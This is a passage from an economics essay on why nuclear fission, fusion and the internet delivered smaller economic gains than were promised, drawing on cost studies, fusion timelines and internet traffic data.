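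Delays caused by objectors explain only a small part of the increase from $290 to $2,225, though many supporters of nuclear power blame protesters for the part that other causes don't explain. In *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants*, Cohen (1979) examined 116 American reactors whose owners applied for licences between 1966 and 1974. Objectors who took part in the licensing hearings could cause long delays, which raised a plant's cost by as much as 10%. The longest delays came when objectors challenged the government's rules on emergencies, because the licensing boards had no authority to decide how much risk of a catastrophe was acceptable. Cohen found no sign that objectors could force major changes in design.

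Her estimate leaves out the cost of the safety rules themselves, which applied to contested and uncontested plants alike. As regulators tightened the rules, builders had to add equipment to plants they had already designed and sometimes tear out finished work. These changes probably cost much more than the hearings did.

Regulation, too, is only part of the explanation. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) breaks down American construction costs by component. Indirect expenses, such as engineering and supervision, accounted for more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. On recent projects, workers' output per hour was as low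 as one-thirteenth of what the industry had expected. Regulation may have indirectly caused some of this lost productivity, since workers get little done while they wait for an inspector or a revised drawing.

Interest then made every delay more expensive. Suppose a utility pays 10% on its borrowing and spends $1 billion evenly over the construction period. If construction takes five years, as officially assumed in 1974, the plant costs about $1.3 billion by the time it opens. If it takes eight years, as was typical for plants due to open in the mid-1980s, the plant costs about $1.5 billion. The three extra years add a further 18% to the cost of the same plant.

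Comparing countries helps to separate these causes. In *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016) collected construction costs, excluding interest, for 349 reactors in seven countries. They found that costs rose rapidly in the United States but much more slowly in most other countries. In South Korea, the cost per kilowatt fell by about half between the early 1970s and 2008. The Korean figures came from the industry and outsiders could not easily check them, but if they are even roughly right, rising costs are not inherent in nuclear technology. South Korea ordered reactors steadily, repeated its designs and often built several reactors on one site.

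France also standardised its reactors. One state-owned utility ordered nearly all of them, and objectors had far less power than in the United States. Even so, the French national audit office reported in 2012 that the cost per kilowatt had risen from about €1,070 at Fessenheim, which opened in the late 1970s, to €2,060 at Chooz, which entered full service in 2000 (both in 2010 euros). Civaux, the last plant of that generation, cost €1,370. Hearings and lawsuits are therefore unlikely to explain the whole American increase, since French costs rose without them, though much less. Larger, more complicated designs and stricter safety standards probably raised costs in both countries, while frequent changes during construction, poor management and a different design at almost every site made the American increase much larger.

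### Slower demand after 1973

Many of the cancelled reactors would have been unnecessary even at the expected price. Electricity use in industrial countries had grown by 7% to 8% a year for twenty years, and planners expected this to continue. When growth slowed after the 1973 oil shock, they were slow to accept it. In *Predictions, Prescriptions, and Policy*, the energy economist William Hogan describes how American utilities published nearly the same growth line each year, moved to start one year later. The forecasts fan out when plotted together.

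Hogan's explanation is that the planners had left out prices. When a fuel becomes expensive, people can do little in the first months, but over ten or twenty years they replace cars, furnaces and factories with ones that use less. Between 1973 and 2000, American output more than doubled while total energy use rose by about 30%. Tybout had expected income and energy use to keep growing at nearly the same rate, but they did so only while energy was cheap.

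Global Chance, a French group critical of the nuclear industry, counts 138 American reactors that utilities cancelled and 103 in service. The IAEA (1989) named slower growth in demand as one reason for cancellations and delays.

Slow growth in electricity demand would have caused a severe shortfall in nuclear power on its own. By a rough calculation, though, high costs and other obstacles to construction did more. The cheapest plan in the 1972 breeder update had American utilities building 1,384 GW of nuclear capacity between 1970 and 1999. Electricity use in 2000 was 38% of the forecast, so the same plan, scaled down to match, would have had them building about 530 GW, but the country had only 98 GW. Planners therefore overestimated demand by a factor of 2.6, and nuclear power's part in meeting it by a factor of more than five.

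The two causes also reinforced each other. Expensive new plants pushed up electricity prices, which discouraged demand. A utility that no longer urgently needed a half-built reactor had reason to slow construction, which meant paying interest for longer.

### What cheap nuclear power would have added

Utilities built so few reactors because of the costs. Those costs don't show what the United States would have gained if reactors had been cheap enough to halve the cost of generating electricity by 2000.

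The gain depends on electricity's share of output. The calculation below uses two estimates of that share, 2% from stpeter.im and 4% from Baqaee and Farhi. It counts all spending on electricity as the cost of generation, which makes the estimated gain larger.

| Electricity's share of output | Gain if people use no more electricity | Gain if they use more (Cobb–Douglas) | Extra growth per year over 25 years |
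|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 0.04 to 0.06 points |
| 4% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 0.08 to 0.12 points |

If generation makes up only half of the bill, all these gains are roughly half as large. But the extra investment that Hulten estimated might nearly double the final gain, to about 5.5% in the most favourable case.

These are large sums. In an economy the size of today's United States, 1% of GDP is about $300 billion a year, many times what the government ever spent on reactor research. A programme with a good chance of halving the cost of electricity would have been well worth paying for, but it would not have greatly raised the rate of economic growth.

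To compare the two limits, suppose a transformation means raising growth from 2% to 3% a year for 25 years, which would leave the country 28% richer than otherwise. Halving the cost of electricity would have supplied 1.4 to 2.9 percentage points of that 28%, which the United States lost because nuclear power never became cheap. The other 25 or so points were out of reach at any plausible cost, because electricity was too small a part of the economy. By this standard, high costs account for 5% to 10% of the shortfall and electricity's small share of the economy accounts for the rest. If we include the extra investment, the part due to cost rises to about a fifth.

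How much each cause explains depends on which failure we are asking about. The small-share argument doesn't explain why the United States had 98 GW of nuclear capacity in 2000 instead of 1,384 GW, because a technology can take over a small industry completely. Costs, slow growth in demand and public opposition explain that shortfall.

The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission had an answer to arithmetic of this kind in its 1969 study, which argued that even small savings on energy would open up new uses. The study described complexes in which reactors would power factories and turn seawater into fresh water for nearby farms. The Cobb–Douglas column allows for some extra use, but not for new industries. Nobody could test the idea properly, because American reactors never produced electricity cheaply enough to make such complexes worth building.

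### France as a test

France is the closest example of a large country carrying out its nuclear plans. After the oil shock, its government committed to building reactors on a huge scale. Nuclear power supplied about a quarter of French electricity in 1980 and more than three-quarters by 2000, close to the 80% or more that Goodman and Krymm thought reactors would supply if cost were the only consideration.

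French growth did not speed up. Income per person grew by a little under 2% a year in the 1980s and 1990s, far more slowly than in the 1960s, when France had hardly any nuclear power. Italy closed its last reactors in 1990 and grew about as fast as France over those two decades. Many other things affected both countries, so the comparison can rule out a large acceleration but not a small benefit. If French reactors cut the cost of generation by a fifth and electricity was 2% of output, the gain would be only 0.4% of output, too small to see in the growth figures.

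France's nuclear programme also let it burn much less oil and coal, so its air was cleaner and it was less exposed to the next rise in oil prices. GDP includes few of these benefits directly. A government that wanted secure energy supplies could reasonably regard the programme as a success even if it made the country no richer.

French planners also overestimated demand. In 1973 they expected the country to use 400 terawatt-hours of electricity in 1985 and 750 in 2000 (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). According to Global Chance, it used 303 and 430. The group argues that France was left with too many reactors for its own needs, which made nuclear power less economical and discouraged energy saving and renewable sources. Because most of a reactor's costs are fixed, spare capacity also raised the cost of each kilowatt-hour France sold.

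France therefore tests only one of the two limits. It removed the obstacles to construction, and growth stayed ordinary. But French reactors never came close to halving the cost of electricity, so France provides no direct evidence of what such a fall would do, and the only estimate is the calculation above.

### Nuclear power in 2025 and 2026

Nuclear power's share of world electricity has been falling for decades. Nuclear Engineering International's *The future is changing* reports a share of 16% in 1999 and forecasts 12% for 2020. By 2024 the share was about 9%. Reactors were producing slightly more electricity than in 1999, but total electricity use had roughly doubled.

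The world had 417 working reactors at the end of 2024, with a capacity of 377 GW, according to *IAEA increases its nuclear growth projections*, a summary by the Spanish industry association Foro Nuclear. Capacity was only 7 GW higher than at the end of 2006. Another 62 reactors, with a capacity of about 64 GW, were under construction. Even if a quarter of these were finished by the end of 2026 and no old reactors closed, world capacity would rise by only about 4%.

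Forecasters are becoming more optimistic again. The IAEA has raised its projections five years in a row and now expects nuclear capacity of between 561 GW and about 990 GW in 2050. In the high case, small modular reactors, which manufacturers hope to build largely in factories, would provide 24% of the new capacity. Even the high figure is below the low end of the range the agency gave in 1980 for the year 2000.

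One reason for the new interest is the electricity that data centres use. The International Energy Agency (2025) estimated in *Energy and AI* that they consumed about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world total, and expected them to consume about 945 by 2030. Meeting that increase with nuclear power alone would take about 70 GW of new reactors running at 85% of capacity, slightly more than the total under construction. Few reactors ordered now could open by 2030, so technology companies have turned first to existing plants. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy twenty years of output from a closed reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania once its owner restarts it. Restarting a reactor avoids most of the cost of building a new one.

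## What has been promised for fusion, and how much would cheap fusion add?

A fusion reactor would get its heat by joining light atoms, as the sun does. Most designs use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. According to *Fusion reactors* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2017), they react about 24 orders of magnitude more readily than the ordinary hydrogen in the sun. They still have to reach about 100 million degrees. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, an electrically charged gas, and contact with any solid wall would ruin it. Magnetic confinement uses magnets to hold the plasma away from the walls, usually in a ring-shaped machine called a tokamak. Inertial confinement uses lasers to crush a small pellet of fuel so quickly that it burns before it can fly apart.

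Physicists measure progress by energy gain, a term with two meanings that news reports often confuse. Fuel gain is the energy that fusion releases divided by the energy that reaches the fuel. Plant gain is the electricity the whole plant generates divided by the electricity it uses. Suppose a heating system turns half its electricity into heat in the fuel, and a turbine turns 40% of the plant's heat back into electricity. Delivering 100 units of heat to the fuel takes 200 units of electricity. Generating those 200 units again takes 500 units of heat, 400 from fusion and 100 from the heating system. A fuel gain of 4 therefore gives a plant gain of only 1, which leaves no electricity to sell or to run the magnets and pumps.

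In *The Role of Fusion Energy in a Decarbonized Electricity System*, Armstrong, Field and colleagues (2024) describe a typical plant with 1,000 megawatts of fusion power that would generate 438 megawatts of electricity, use 111 itself and send 327 to the grid. They expect fusion plants to use 20% to 35% of the electricity they generate, compared with 4% to 5% for a large fission plant.

### Early predictions and false alarms

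The first announcement of success came in March 1951, when President Juan Perón claimed that Argentina had produced controlled thermonuclear reactions. According to Inference, he believed the fusion device would end the country's energy shortages. Argentine physicists who later inspected the work found nothing to support the claim.

In August 1955, less than a year after Strauss promised electricity too cheap to meter, the physicist Homi Bhabha opened a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva. Bhabha, who led India's atomic programme, predicted that scientists would learn to control fusion within two decades. He thought this would solve the world's energy problems for good, because the fuel would be as plentiful as the heavy hydrogen in the oceans. By 1975, no machine had come close to a fuel gain of 1. His economic reasoning was doubtful, because plentiful fuel makes energy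 cheap only if the machine that burns it is cheap.

In January 1958, British scientists thought they were ahead of schedule on fusion. Their ZETA machine at Harwell had emitted neutrons, which fusion produces, and the laboratory's director, Sir John Cockcroft, told reporters he was 90% certain that they came from fusion in a hot plasma. The laboratory withdrew the claim in May. The plasma was unstable, and electric fields inside it had produced the neutrons by accelerating a small number of nuclei into each other, while the rest of the gas stayed much too cold for fusion. Dean (2004), in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*, writes that plasma proved much harder to contain than scientists had hoped, and that the United States, Britain and Russia declassified their fusion research in 1958.

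Cold fusion was a bigger public sensation. In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that a tabletop cell of heavy water and palladium had produced more heat than any chemical reaction could. Such a cell would have needed no giant magnets or lasers, so it might have made electricity much cheaper than a tokamak could. Most laboratories that repeated the experiment found no such effect, and by November a panel advising the Department of Energy had judged the evidence unconvincing.

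Conventional fusion research made progress in the meantime. After Soviet scientists reported good results from the tokamak in the late 1960s, other countries copied it, and by Dean's account confinement improved by a factor of several million over the next two decades. Officials did not always exaggerate these results. According to Herman's *Fusion* (1990), the national press reported a Princeton experiment as a breakthrough, which infuriated the energy secretary, James Schlesinger, and the heads of the fusion programme. The Energy Department eventually allowed a low-key news conference.

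### The American plan of 1976

The most detailed forecast came after the oil shock, from the US Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), the agency then responsible for nuclear research. ERDA's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) set a date for a demonstration reactor at each of five levels of effort. Companies would readily be able to design commercial plants from this reactor.

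| Level of effort | Demonstration reactor | Cost from 1978 (billions of 1978 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| I. Research at a steady level | possibly never | no total |
| II. Moderately expanding | about 2005 | 16.2 |
| III. Aggressive | 1998 | 15.5 |
| IV. Accelerated | early to mid-1990s | 14.8 |
| V. Maximum effective effort | about 1990 | 20.1 |

A faster programme would not have cost more in total, except at the fastest level. Slower programmes would have built much the same machines while paying scientists and running laboratories for longer, so level IV was the cheapest. But Congress had to decide how much to spend each year, and the aggressive programme needed $410 million in 1978 and almost $900 million a year by the late 1980s, before inflation.

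The planners also warned that experimental results could change the dates. They planned to choose in 1979 which large machine to build next. If the results were too unclear to decide then, the demonstration reactor could slip from 1998 to 2004, even with aggressive funding.

### Did the dates slip because the money never came?

Supporters of fusion often say that governments never paid for the programme that the forecasts assumed. Steven Cowley, a British physicist, told the *New Yorker* that the United States had spent about as much as the lowest funding level in the 1976 study, which he called nearly "the maximum amount you could spend in order to never get there" (quoted in Steger 2021).

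He is right that the money did not come. Funding started well, and HuffPost reports that by 1977 the United States was spending over $1 billion a year on magnetic fusion in present-day dollars. But the government requested $396 million for 1981, according to *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg 2000). That was roughly $300 million in 1978 dollars, less than half the $648 million in the aggressive plan. The 1990 budget was $318 million, or about $170 million in 1978 dollars, when the aggressive plan called for $746 million and even the moderate one for $613 million.

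In 1980 Congress passed the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act, which called for a 20-year, $20 billion effort to build a demonstration plant by about 2000. Dean, who had led the planning team in 1976, writes that the government never carried it out. President Reagan took office in January 1981 and declared the energy crisis over. Fusion budgets fell from the mid-1980s, and between 1995 and 1996 Congress cut funding by a third, from $365 million to $244 million.

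Lack of money therefore explains why nobody built an American demonstration reactor by 1998. But even if Congress had paid for the reactor, it might still have opened late or not at all. The best evidence is that the fusion machines governments did pay for were late.

- The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton was due to start in mid-1981 and started in December 1982. It didn't use a mixture of deuterium and tritium until the end of 1993. In 1994 it released about 10.7 megawatts of fusion power while taking in about 40 megawatts of heating, a fuel gain of 0.27.
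- The National Ignition Facility, a giant laser in California, was to ignite a fuel pellet around 2010, according to Dean. It first released more fusion energy than its laser delivered in December 2022.
- ITER, an international tokamak in France, began in 2006 with a budget of $6 billion and a completion date of 2016. By early 2024, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) put the cost at about $22 billion. The project has since postponed the start of research to 2034 and full deuterium-tritium operation to 2039.

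ITER is the weakest of these examples, because dividing the work among 35 countries probably caused much of the delay. Dean also argues that a smaller American tokamak, proposed around 1990 and never built, would probably have achieved ignition by 2004. Even so, a funded programme would have had to finish several new machines on time, each depending on results from the one before. For a demonstration reactor, some years after 1998 seems a more reasonable guess than 1998.

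The lack of money also partly reflected doubts about fusion's value. The 1976 planners listed the "perceived need" for fusion as one factor that would determine its pace. That need looked much less urgent when oil became cheap again and electricity demand slowed, and a government that expected little economic benefit from fusion had little reason to spend billions to get it sooner.

Later committees pushed the target date back. In 1990 an advisory panel told the Energy Department to aim for a demonstration plant in 2025 and to nearly double the budget by 1996. The budget didn't rise, and after the cuts of 1996 the programme had no target date. In 2021 the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine called for a pilot plant by 2035 to 2040 (Dunn 2021). The government has recently shown more interest. The Energy Department announced a new Office of Fusion in November 2025, according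 to Fusion Energy Base's *Recalling a Prediction of the 1996 US Fusion Restructuring Plan*.

| Year of forecast | Who made it | What they expected | Wait (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Homi Bhabha | controlled fusion by 1975 | 20 |
| 1976 | ERDA, aggressive plan | demonstration reactor in 1998 | 22 |
| 1980 | US Congress | demonstration plant by 2000 | 20 |
| 1990 | Energy Department's advisory panel | demonstration plant in 2025 | 35 |
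| 2021 | National Academies | pilot plant by 2035 to 2040 | 14 to 19 |

### The National Ignition Facility

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory built the laser at its National Ignition Facility mainly for nuclear weapons research. On 5 December 2022, the laser delivered 2.05 megajoules to a target, and fusion reactions in the fuel inside released 3.15 megajoules. This was the first laboratory fusion experiment to release more energy than was delivered to the target. The laser drew about 300 megajoules of electricity for the shot, roughly a hundred times what the fusion reactions released.

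| Date | Laser energy (MJ) | Fusion yield (MJ) | Fuel gain | Yield divided by electricity drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 2.05 | 3.15 | 1.5 | 1.0% |
| July 2023 | 2.05 | 3.88 | 1.9 | 1.3% |
| February 2024 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 2.4 | 1.7% |
| April 2025 | 2.08 | 8.6 | 4.1 | 2.9% |

The yield nearly tripled in less than two and a half years with almost the same laser energy, but it is still small. The 8.6 megajoules released in April 2025 equal 2.4 kilowatt-hours, about what an electric oven uses in an hour. To produce 1,000 megawatts of fusion power, a plant would have to fire 116 such shots every second, and the facility fires a few a day at most.

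Comparing the yield with the 300 megajoules is a little unfair, because the designers never tried to make the laser efficient. Newer lasers might turn 10% of their electricity into light. With a 40% efficient turbine, the plant would then need a fuel gain of 25 to power its own laser, and about 100 for the laser to use only a quarter of the plant's electricity. The April 2025 result was short of that higher gain by a factor of about 25. The target assembly, which each shot destroys, would also have to become extremely cheap.

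### What private companies have promised

Armstrong and colleagues counted more than 40 companies working on fusion in 2024. In October 2025, a commission convened by SCSP, a Washington think tank, wrote that the winner of the international fusion race could enjoy "virtually limitless" electricity and industrial heat (SCSP, 2025). The companies have given dates that investors and customers can check.

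Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which grew out of MIT, is building a tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts. SPARC uses new superconductors that allow much stronger magnets. If the plasma stays equally stable, doubling the magnetic field gives sixteen times the fusion power from the same volume. SPARC's designers expect 140 megawatts from a plasma one-fortieth the size of ITER's, which would produce 500 megawatts. The company successfully tested a full-size magnet in September 2021, as planned. It first expected to have SPARC running in 2025, but in January 2026 it expected to switch the machine on in 2027. It plans to open a 400-megawatt power station in Virginia in the early 2030s, and Google has agreed to buy half the output.

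Helion, in Washington state, has the earliest delivery date. In 2023 it agreed to supply Microsoft with at least 50 megawatts from a plant due to start in 2028, and it began building on the site in 2025. Helion expected its previous machine, Polaris, to demonstrate electricity production in 2024, but Polaris only began operating at the end of that year.

Two older companies have moved their dates further. General Fusion, a Canadian company, announced in 2021 that it would open a demonstration plant in England in 2025. It later moved the date to 2027, then put the project aside to build a smaller machine in Canada. In early 2019 the head of TAE Technologies, a California company, expected it to bring a reactor to market within five years. By the end of 2025 the company was aiming for first power in 2031.

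So far companies have met some dates for components and missed most dates for complete machines. Their promises to supply paying customers, which matter most to the economy, don't fall due until 2028 or later. Even a working 50-megawatt plant would show only that fusion can produce electricity for a customer, not that it can do so cheaply.

### Lidsky's objection and the cost of the plant

The best-known economic criticism of fusion came from Lawrence Lidsky, a nuclear engineer at MIT who had by then worked on fusion for about twenty years. In "The Trouble with Fusion", published in *Technology Review*, Lidsky (1983) accepted that scientists might well get deuterium and tritium to burn and called this a worthy scientific goal. But he objected that the resulting reactor would be large, complicated, expensive and unreliable, and that "no one will want it".

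Lidsky's argument starts from the neutrons, which carry away 80% of the energy from this reaction. They damage the reactor's structure and make it radioactive. The walls therefore need regular replacement, and machines have to do it because of the radioactivity. Thick layers of material must surround the plasma to absorb the neutrons, make new tritium and protect the magnets. He estimated that the plasma and these layers would have a radius of at least five metres. A fission reactor produces its heat in about a tenth of the volume. Since utilities could already buy fission reactors, he argued, a fusion reactor would have to be much better to be worth developing.

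In *Commentaries on Criticisms of Magnetic Fusion*, Stacey (1999), a fusion researcher at the Georgia Institute of Technology, answers Lidsky point by point. He puts the minimum radius at three to four metres because physicists had learned to confine plasma better. He agrees that neutron damage is serious and that a stainless steel inner wall would need replacing about once a year, but he expects new alloys to last much longer. Parts more than half a metre from the plasma would last for the life of the plant. He also rejects Lidsky's preferred solution, fuels that produce few or no neutrons, because they would give 50 to 100 times less power from the same plasma at the same pressure.

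Stacey wins several of the engineering arguments, but his own cost figures support Lidsky's main conclusion. He expected electricity from fusion in the middle of the twenty-first century to cost about 25% more than from coal, 50% more than from advanced fission reactors and twice as much as from gas. He notes that these figures include no carbon tax and no credit for fusion's less troublesome waste. Without such help, few utilities would have bought fusion plants at those prices. *Fusion Research with a Future*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that a panel of utility engineers set an even stricter test in 1994. The panel wanted fusion to cost less over a plant's life than proven alternatives, to make up for the risk of buying something new.

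Nearly free fuel would do little to make fusion power cheap, as was the case with fission. The 1976 plan listed fuel "at essentially zero cost" first among fusion's advantages. Armstrong and colleagues estimate that a plant would use about $15,000 of deuterium a year and make its own tritium, but would cost $2.8 billion to build, or $8,500 per kilowatt. Their other assumptions give the following costs if the plant runs at 85% of capacity.

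| Part of the cost | Cents per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Capital | 7.6 |
| Fixed operation and maintenance | 1.1 |
| Other running costs, including replacement parts | 1.2 |
| Deuterium | 0.0006 |
| Total | about 10 |

If deuterium cost a hundred times as much, the electricity would cost less than 1% more. If the plant ran at only 40% of capacity, as Armstrong and colleagues assume for the first plants, the cost of electricity would double to about 20 cents. Early fission plants also ran well below capacity. Fusion could produce cheap electricity only if companies learned to build cheap, reliable plants.

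The turbine and related equipment, which have little to do with fusion, account for $1,700 of the $8,500 per kilowatt. Even if the reactor were free and never needed repairs, the capital charge on this equipment would be about 1.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, before staff and transmission. Some designs, including Helion's, would avoid the turbine by drawing electricity directly from the plasma, but no one has yet shown that this can be done economically.

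Supporters reply, with good reason, that a fusion plant could run on a still winter night, when wind and solar farms produce nothing, so its electricity would be worth more than average. But a plant that earns its money mainly at such times is hard to finance. In one of Armstrong and colleagues' models, which covered New England under a tight limit on emissions, a plant costing $8,500 per kilowatt earned 57% of its market revenue in 1% of the hours and fell short of its required revenue in 16 of 20 simulated years.

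### An estimate of fusion's effect on world output

Armstrong and colleagues also added fusion to a model of the world economy that covers 18 regions and the trade between them. In the model, countries cut emissions quickly enough to limit warming to 1.5°C, and world electricity use more than triples by 2100. The first commercial fusion plants open in 2035, and their cost falls as companies gain experience. The researchers ran the model at four levels of fusion cost and, for two of them, compared world GDP with and without fusion.

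| Cost per kilowatt in 2050 | Cost per kilowatt in 2100 | Share of world electricity in 2075 | Share in 2100 | Gain in total world GDP, 2035–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $11,300 | $6,000 | 4% | 10% | no estimate |
| $8,000 (main case) | $4,300 | 15% | 27% | 0.4% |
| $5,600 | $3,000 | 22% | 38% | 0.9% |
| $2,800 | $1,500 | 30% | 50% | no estimate |

The researchers are also correct that the gain is worth trillions of dollars. Over 65 years, it totals $68 trillion in the main case and $175 trillion in the cheaper-fusion case. Discounted at 6% a year, these sums are worth $3.6 trillion and $8.7 trillion today. That is far more than any government has spent on fusion, so the research could easily be worth paying for.

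Fusion has a very small effect on growth. The gains of 0.4% and 0.9% are averages over a period that begins with almost no fusion, so the gain at the end must be larger. If the gain builds up steadily while the world economy grows by about 2% a year, output in 2100 is about 0.7% higher in the main case and 1.5% higher in the cheaper one. This adds about 0.01 percentage points to annual growth in the main case and 0.02 in the cheaper one.

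Several of the assumptions favour fusion. The study compares a world with fusion to one that must cut its emissions without it, which makes a new source of clean electricity more valuable. The model also keeps fission almost flat in the United States and Europe, on the grounds that the public and regulators would resist it, but places no such limit on fusion. Fission plants cost about $7,000 per kilowatt in the study's 2021 figures, less than fusion plants would cost in 2050 in the main case. If voters came to accept fission, or objected to fusion plants as well, fusion would be worth less.

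The study came from MIT, whose fusion centre took part, with support from the Italian energy company Eni, an investor in Commonwealth Fusion Systems. Neither had an obvious reason to understate fusion's importance. The International Atomic Energy Agency published an adapted version in its *World Fusion Outlook 2025* (Witkowski, 2025, *MITEI fusion study informs International Atomic Energy Agency's "World Fusion Outlook 2025"*). The same researchers adapted it, so the agency's report is not independent confirmation.

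Other assumptions may make the estimate too low. The study covers only electricity, so it leaves out hydrogen, industrial heat and any industries that would appear only if energy became very cheap. It also gives no GDP figure for its cheapest plants, which supply half the world's electricity by 2100. If they raised total output over the period by 2%, five times as much as in the main case, world growth would be about 0.05 percentage points a year faster by the same calculation.

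## What was promised for the internet, and who doubted it?

The internet became cheap and spread quickly, whereas nuclear power never became cheap and no fusion plant has yet sold electricity. According to *The Emerging Digital Economy*, a 1998 US Commerce Department report by Margherio, Henry and colleagues, radio took 38 years to reach 50 million people, television took 13, and the internet took 4 once it opened to the public.

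People made three kinds of claims about the internet in the late 1990s. The first was about how many people would go online and how much data they would send, the second was about what shares in internet companies were worth, and the third was about how much more the whole country would produce per hour of work. Both enthusiasts and doubters often treated evidence for one kind of claim as evidence for another.

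### Forecasts of a long boom

In July 1997 *Wired* magazine published "The Long Boom" by Peter Schwartz, a futurist, and Peter Leyden, its features editor. They predicted sustained growth that "could eventually double the world's economy every dozen years" (quoted in Wibbels, *Wired Magazine 1997*). Doubling that fast requires growth of about 6% a year, twice the usual rate, and would make the world economy more than four times as large after 25 years. In a later book version, written with a third author, they based their vision on growth of 4% to 6%, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

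Will Dunn (2022), in *The end of the Long Boom*, calls Schwartz and Leyden's Long Boom "a smug neoliberal fantasy", since it relied on open markets and free trade as well as technology. But they offered it as a scenario and listed ten things that could spoil it, including that the new technologies might fail to raise productivity as expected. Jason Kottke's *Revisiting the Long Boom* discusses the list.

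The Commerce Department was more careful. Its staff estimated that the information technology industries, computing and communications, had grown from 4.9% of the economy in 1985 to 8.2% in 1998 and had recently supplied more than a quarter of real economic growth. But they admitted that government data showed little direct evidence of higher productivity in many of the industries that bought the equipment.

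An industry with 8% of GDP that produces 15% more each year adds 1.2 percentage points to growth, which is more than a quarter of the roughly 4.4% that the US economy grew in 1997. The cost of a given amount of microprocessor power fell by about half every year between 1991 and 1997, so each dollar of sales bought far more computing. Some of the extra output came from workers and capital that moved into IT from other industries, so the department's figure overstates the gain in productivity. Even so, IT had a much better chance than electricity of affecting national growth, because at 8% of GDP it could add a full percentage point a year by becoming about 13% more productive each year.

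Alan Greenspan, chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, gave the optimists official support. Margherio and colleagues report that he told Congress that better computing and communications appeared to be "a major force" behind faster growth in output per hour. In 1999 he suggested that the improvement reflected, at least in part, "a more deep-seated, still developing, shift in our economic landscape" (quoted in Robert Gordon's *Productivity Growth, Inflation, and Unemployment*, 2003). This belief affected interest rates. If workers produce more each hour, employers can pay them more without raising prices, so Greenspan saw less need to slow the economy.

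Official budget forecasters expected part of the improvement in productivity growth to last. *The Economy and the Internet* (Rivlin and Litan, 2001) reports that output per hour grew by 1.4% a year from 1973 to 1995 and by about 3% a year after that. The Congressional Budget Office and the White House budget office expected growth to slow to about 2% by 2010. Growth of 2% instead of 1.4% would make the economy 6% larger after ten years, and the government would collect taxes on the difference. In January 2001 the Congressional Budget Office projected surpluses of $5.6 trillion over the next decade. The surpluses disappeared within two years, mostly because of tax cuts, new spending and a recession.

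### Internet traffic and the telecoms crash

The most influential claim in the Commerce Department's report was that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. The department credited this figure to UUNET, a large internet carrier owned by the telephone company WorldCom. AP then reported it as something "the government said", so the public received a company's estimate of demand for its own product as an official finding.

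Doubling every 100 days means growing about 12.5-fold a year. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko compared such claims with the measurements they could find in *Growth of the Internet* (2001). Traffic had grown almost that fast in 1995 and 1996, rising about 90-fold in two years, but by 1997 it was about doubling each year, as it had in the early 1990s. Both men worked for AT&T, a competitor of WorldCom, but they note that other observers had reached the same conclusion. The last column below shows how much traffic there would have been if it had doubled every 100 days from the end of 1997, starting from the middle of their estimate.

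| December | Estimated US traffic (terabytes a month) | Traffic if it doubled every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 16 | |
| 1996 | 1,500 | |
| 1997 | 2,500 to 4,000 | 3,250 |
| 1998 | 5,000 to 8,000 | 41,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000 to 16,000 | 510,000 |
| 2000 | 20,000 to 35,000 | 6,400,000 |

After three years, the rule would have overstated traffic by a factor of about 200. Many people believed traffic was growing even faster, doubling every three months. Coffman and Odlyzko calculated that if traffic had grown at that rate from the end of 1994, every American internet user would have been receiving about 5 megabits a second, day and night, by the end of 2000. That was roughly a hundred times what an ordinary household modem could carry.

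They also tested the common belief that users would fill any new capacity at once. In May 1998 JANET, the British academic network, doubled the capacity of its link to the United States, and its press release described brisk use of the new line. But according to JANET's own statistics, traffic from the United States rose by less than a third over the next two weeks. On working days, the link went from nearly 60% full to about 35% full.

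The mistake about traffic made it seem safe to build far too much capacity. If traffic grows 12.5-fold a year, a network with ten times the capacity it needs will be full in 11 months. If traffic doubles each year, filling it takes more than three years, while the owner pays interest on its debts and competes with other owners of empty cables. Coffman and Odlyzko attribute the telecoms crash of 2000 to investors discovering that the capacity built or under construction greatly exceeded traffic. Easy borrowing also contributed, as did engineers learning to send much more data through each fibre. WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002 after an accounting fraud.

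Even accurate traffic figures were a poor guide to the internet's share of the economy. At the end of 2000, American mobile phone users generated about 1,500 terabytes a month, a small fraction of internet traffic, but they paid about $49 billion a year. Internet customers paid less than $25 billion, or about 0.25% of GDP. In the simplest version of the small-share argument, free internet access would have made Americans about 0.25% richer.

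### Robert Solow and the missing productivity

Doubts about computers predate the public internet. In *We'd Better Watch Out*, a review of a book about manufacturing, Solow (1987) wrote a sentence that economists still quote: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Companies had been buying computers for years, but productivity growth had slowed. Solow was describing that record and made no forecast.

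*The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) reviews economists' proposed explanations. The first is that computers made up too little of GDP and of the country's capital stock for anyone to expect a large effect. According to Left Business Observer, the economist Daniel Sichel used growth accounting to estimate that computers supplied just 5% of US economic growth between 1970 and 1992.

Growth accounting weights the growth of each kind of capital by the share of national income it earns. If computers earn 0.6% of income and their quantity grows by 25% a year, they add 0.15 percentage points to growth, which is 5% of a 3% growth rate. If this small share explains why Solow could not see computers in the productivity statistics, his remark is no reason to think they would never matter. Their contribution would rise as they became a larger part of the capital stock, and by 1996 IT already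 made up 45% of American businesses' spending on equipment.

### Paul Krugman and the fax machine

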